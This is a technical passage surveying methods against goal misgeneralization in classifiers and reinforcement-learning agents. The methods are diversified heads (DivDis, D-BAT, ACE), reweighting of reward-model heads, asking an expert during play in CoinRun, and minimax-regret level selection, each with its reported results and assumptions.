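Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds. In the training set, every landbird was on land and every waterbird was on water. The unlabelled photographs also included landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. The table shows accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, with two heads or networks in each case.

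| Method | Accuracy on the worst combination |
|---|---|
| Average of two separately trained networks | 34.8% |
| Better of two separately trained networks, chosen with labels | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

Labels alone added about one point, presumably because neither of the separately trained networks had learned to rely on the bird. Nearly all the improvement came from training the heads to differ.

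D-BAT, from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, uses the same kind of information but trains separate networks in turn. The first trains normally. The second also has to fit the labelled data, but it pays a penalty on each unlabelled example for agreeing with the first. With two classes, the penalty is

$$A=-\ln\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1)+p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two networks' probabilities for each class. If both are 99% sure of the same class, $A$ is 3.9. If they are 99% sure of different classes, it is 0.02.

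Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in the colour-and-shape example. If the first model uses only colour, and the new examples are those in which colour and shape point to different classes, the second model will use only shape. The proof depends on the new data containing such examples.

In the D-BAT experiments, the better of two networks, chosen on validation images, reached 90.2% on digits whose colour had matched the label in training, compared with 12.3% for an ordinary network. On the stacked digits and vehicles from the work on simplicity bias, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 73.3%. It rose only to 58.0% when the unlabelled images showed frogs, cats and other subjects instead of cars and trucks. So the extra examples don't have to come from the exact situations the network will face, but it can help a lot if they do.

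When networks disagree, their averaged prediction is uncertain, which can serve as a warning. After training on five kinds of CIFAR-10 image, deep ensembles often gave their chosen class a probability above 0.9 on images of unfamiliar things. D-BAT ensembles mostly stayed below 0.7, but their accuracy on familiar images was 0.8 points lower. An agent that acts only when its models agree would benefit, because it would stop in more of the situations where its training doesn't determine what to do.

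### How much disagreement to ask for

Both methods make an assumption about how the features relate in the new data. DivDis works best when the features are unrelated. If colour and shape always point to opposite classes, one prediction determines the other, so the mutual information is 0.69, as high as for two heads that both follow colour. D-BAT works best when the features always point to opposite classes. When they agree on half of the new examples, it penalizes the second network for agreeing with the first even where both are right.

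In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) varied this relation and found that accuracy could fall up to 30 percentage points below a method's best case. Adding more models did not help. On the bird photographs, D-BAT's best network had the same 57.1% worst-combination accuracy with two, three, four or five networks to choose from.

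In theory, adding more candidates may not be enough. A flexible network can fit the training data and still label the new examples in almost any way, so 100 new examples with two classes allow $2^{100}$ labellings. Benoit and colleagues prove that 199 candidates can all do no better than chance on those 100 examples, even if no two agree on more than half of them. The methods succeed in practice because networks' bias toward simple functions, which causes the original problem, also tends to make the second candidate a simple one.

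The choice of network also matters. Benoit and colleagues kept the training data fixed and built two sets of unlabelled images for D-BAT. With one set, a basic fully connected network reached 89.2% accuracy and a standard image network 56.7%. With the other, the fully connected network reached 55.4% and the image network 77.0%. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that if new examples are easy to tell apart from training examples, the second network may disagree with the first by learning that difference instead of another feature that predicts the label.

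*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that trains the heads to disagree on only some of the new examples. The designers set a minimum rate at which the candidate features should disagree. With a minimum of 10% and 1,000 unlabelled examples, the method picks the 100 examples on which the heads already come closest to disagreeing and trains the heads to give confident, opposite answers on those. It does not train the heads on the other 900.

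Across six datasets, this method did better than DivDis and D-BAT when the lower limit on disagreement was correct and fairly close to the real rate. A limit of 50% worked poorly when the features disagreed less often than that, because it forced the heads to disagree on examples where both features gave the same answer. Designers can estimate the rate by trying several limits and checking when the validation loss gets worse, but Daniels and colleagues call their rule for this somewhat ad hoc.

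### ACE on CoinRun

An earlier version of ACE provides the most direct evidence on goal misgeneralization. Armstrong and colleagues first trained an agent on CoinRun in the usual way. The agent then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places. It mostly moved right, received no reward, and saved the images from its first 50 steps in each level.

ACE compared these images with images of rewarded and unrewarded moments in training, and produced two candidate reward functions. One rewarded reaching the right-hand end, and the other rewarded getting the coin. A "prudent" agent maximized the average of the two. For a second agent, a person looked at one high-scoring image for each candidate and picked the one that showed the intended goal. That agent then trained for 100,000 steps in levels with moved coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

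| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Points above the script |
|---|---|---|
| Script that moves and jumps right at random | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| ACE, average of both candidate rewards | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE, after one answer from a person | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The prudent agent's results show that averaging can help when the coin is one of the candidate goals and has half the weight. Separately trained CoinRun agents are unlikely to provide both goals, since they consistently learn to go right. The person's answer added another 6 points because it removed the wrong goal altogether.

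Chance differences between test levels can't explain these results, because with 50,000 levels the standard error of each percentage is about 0.2 points. But Armstrong and colleagues give one result per agent and don't measure how much it would vary between training runs. They also don't report an agent trained on the true reward in levels with moved coins, so we can't tell how much of the remaining 28% is due to a wrong goal and how much to a lack of skill. An agent given the same extra practice with the "go right" reward would have been another useful comparison.

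The algorithm was also proprietary, and the company that developed it ran this test on a single game. Daniels and colleagues have since described a version of ACE in full, but they tested it on image and text classifiers, so their results don't replicate the CoinRun experiment.

### Reweighting candidates with a few labels

If an ensemble already contains the right candidate, a few labelled examples can give it more weight. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) did this with reward models in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, using a method called HyRe. They attached 100 heads to one pretrained network and trained them all on the same preference data. Each head's output includes that of a small, fixed random network, which helps keep the heads different.

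The heads begin with equal weight. HyRe then takes a few labelled examples from the new user or task and sets

$$w_k\propto e^{-L_k}$$

where $L_k$ is the number of those examples that head $k$ gets wrong. This is a generalized form of Bayes' rule, with $e^{-L_k}$ in place of the probability of the data. After five examples, a head with no mistakes has $e^3$, or about 20, times the weight of a head with three.

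The same rule shows how much it helps to add situations that distinguish the goals. In the CoinRun example, the posterior puts 98% on "reach the end" and 2% on "take the coin". Each level in which "reach the end" misses the coin multiplies the odds in favour of the coin by $e$. Four such levels bring the intended goal to 53%, and ten bring it to 99.8%. If the odds against it were a million to one, 14 levels would be enough to overcome them. But no number of levels will help if the intended goal starts with zero weight.

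On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the original reward model with 2 billion parameters was 88.4% accurate, and an equal average of the 100 heads was 87.1% accurate. HyRe reached 88.5% with five labelled examples for each part of the test and 89.7% with ten. The best possible weighting of the same heads would have reached 93.1%, so the equal average did not make full use of them.

In another test, one set of preferences favoured helpful answers and another favoured harmless ones. Reweighting the heads towards harmlessness raised accuracy on the harmlessness set from 50.9% to 57.7%, while retraining the model on harmlessness data reached 73.3%. Apparently, none of the heads judged harmlessness well enough. HyRe gave no improvement on four datasets of text and images from new sources. Lee and colleagues suggest that the heads could not express the right answer there.

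### Asking an expert in CoinRun

Trinh and colleagues let a CoinRun agent ask for help while it played. The expert, a second agent trained on levels with moved coins, chose the action whenever the first agent asked. They used 1,000 levels to compare several rules for when to ask, keeping the rate of asking equal across rules.

Five of the rules measured how uncertain the agent was about its next move. For example, the agent might ask whenever its preferred move had a lower probability than in 80% of the steps it took in ordinary levels. All five improved its score, even when it rarely asked. But the agent mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin there, and seldom when it passed the coin.

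Trinh and colleagues then tried a detector for unusual observations, which used either the game image or the agent's internal state. The detector did better than the uncertainty rules, especially when it used the internal state. But asking the expert for help at random moments also clearly beat the uncertainty rules, and did about as well as the detector. Random requests probably helped because many came early, when the expert could still lead the agent to the coin.

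To find out whether better timing was possible, the researchers trained a separate network on the test levels to decide when to call the expert. Given the game image, it called the expert in 11.4% of steps with the coin present and never without it. Given only the first agent's internal state, it called the expert in 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without. This second version tended to call near ledges, where many of the coins were, and seemed to have no information about the coin itself. Both versions still did much better than any of the earlier rules.

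This evidence that the agent doesn't represent the coin is indirect, because the second network may have failed to use available information, and earlier layers of the agent may still contain some information about the coin. But it is consistent with the agent's behaviour.

If all the members of an ensemble have this problem, combining them can't solve it. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two game screens that differ only in where the coin is, and suppose that $f_m(x)=f_m(x')$ for every member $m$. Then for any rule $g$ that combines their outputs,

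$$g\big(f_1(x),\dots,f_M(x)\big)=g\big(f_1(x'),\dots,f_M(x')\big)$$

This covers means, votes, worst-case scores and every measure of disagreement, so the ensemble can't be used to detect that the coin has moved. Averaging the weights builds a new network, whose outputs could in principle differ between the two screens, but nothing in the averaging would direct that network towards the coin. HyRe can't help either, because it only reweights the members. DivDis, D-BAT and ACE can help, because they train a model to use a feature that the first model ignored. ACE learned its reward functions from game images, so it didn't matter whether the agent's own network represented the coin.

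*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a benchmark for deciding when to ask an expert, with simulated experts in a range of environments. The agent has no contact with the expert during training, which makes the task harder but more realistic.

### Training on the levels with the most regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues change which levels the agent trains on. An adversary searches for levels where the agent has high regret, meaning it gets much less reward than the best possible policy would. The agent trains on those levels, and the adversary searches again.

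Suppose 1% of levels distinguish the intended goal from a proxy goal, and an agent pursuing the proxy goal loses half the possible reward in them. Its average loss over all levels is 0.005, so training may stop without correcting it. If the adversary picks only distinguishing levels, the average loss rises to 0.5. Given the illustrative complexity gap from the cheese experiment, a Bayesian learner would then switch goals after about 1,400 episodes instead of about 242,000.

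Two theorems make the contrast precise. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training, scale rewards to between 0 and 1, and suppose that training finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best value of its objective. Ordinary training maximizes the average reward. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, some policy meets this standard but pursues the proxy goal in the new situations, because failing in a share $\alpha$ of the levels lowers the average reward by at most $\alpha$. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to find that policy.

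Minimax regret training instead minimizes

$$\max_{\Lambda}\,G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

where $G(\pi;\Lambda)$ is the regret of policy $\pi$ on a distribution of levels $\Lambda$. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle be optimal in every one, so the lowest possible value is zero. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of that value has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every distribution of levels, including whatever it meets after training. It can't pursue a proxy goal that costs more than $\varepsilon$ there. The share $\alpha$ doesn't appear in this guarantee, but the guarantee assumes a perfect adversary that can choose any level.

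Real adversaries are weaker. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two kinds in three grid worlds, with $\alpha$ between 0.001% and 10%. One kind keeps a store of levels with high regret and replays them. The other also makes small random edits to those levels. Both need an estimate of the best possible reward in each level, which came from either the highest reward the agent had ever earned there or a solver that computes it exactly.

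| Grid world | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese usually in a corner | Go to the corner | about 10% |
| Cheese usually on a dish | Go to the dish | about 1% |
| Keys that open chests | Collect more keys than needed | about 10% |

In the first grid world, every regret-based method learned the intended goal when 1% of levels distinguished the candidate goals, and some needed fewer. The level-editing adversary with exact regret was robust in all three worlds at every share of such levels above zero, down to one in 100,000. In at least two of the three worlds, ordinary training needed a far larger share than in CoinRun, where moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to change behaviour.

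In the game with keys and chests, the editing adversary did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate regret from the highest reward the agent had earned so far. The levels that distinguish the candidate goals have few chests, so the agent seldom earns a high reward in them by chance. If it has never done well in one of these levels, the estimate will be too low, and the adversary will pass over the level even though the agent needs it.

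With no distinguishing levels ($\alpha=0$), the adversary had none to replay, and its standard edits couldn't create any. When edits could also move the cheese out of the corner, the method could learn the intended goal even from $\alpha=0$. So the designers don't need to know the proxy goal or which levels distinguish it from the intended one, but they need a simulator that can produce such levels and a reward function that is correct in them. A correct reward is easy to provide in CoinRun, because the game always tracks the coin's position. A reward learned from human preferences may be wrong in unusual situations, and the adversary would then train the agent on the mistake.

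### What each method needs

Averaging needs no information beyond the original training data, which makes it much easier to apply than the other methods. But its success depends on how common the intended goal is among the models.

| Method | Information added | What has to be true for it to find the intended goal |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | None | The intended goal carries enough weight among the models |
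| DivDis and D-BAT | Unlabelled new situations, then labels to choose a model | The features come apart in the new situations, and training finds the right one |
| ACE on CoinRun | 50 unlabelled levels, then one answer from a person | One of the candidate rewards is the intended goal |
| HyRe | About 5 to 10 labelled examples | Some heads already give the right answers |
| Asking for help | An expert's moves during play | The agent asks before it is too late |
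| Minimax regret | Reward in distinguishing levels | The adversary can find such levels, and their reward is correct |

If only one model in a hundred has learned the intended goal, a few good labels can identify that model, but averaging can't. The designers have to obtain those labels in situations where the candidate goals call for different behavior. If they can already produce many such situations with the correct reward, ordinary training on them may be enough. The more elaborate methods are most useful when such situations are rare or labels are expensive. None of these methods covers a new situation that the designers neither collected nor could generate, unless someone is available to answer the agent's questions.
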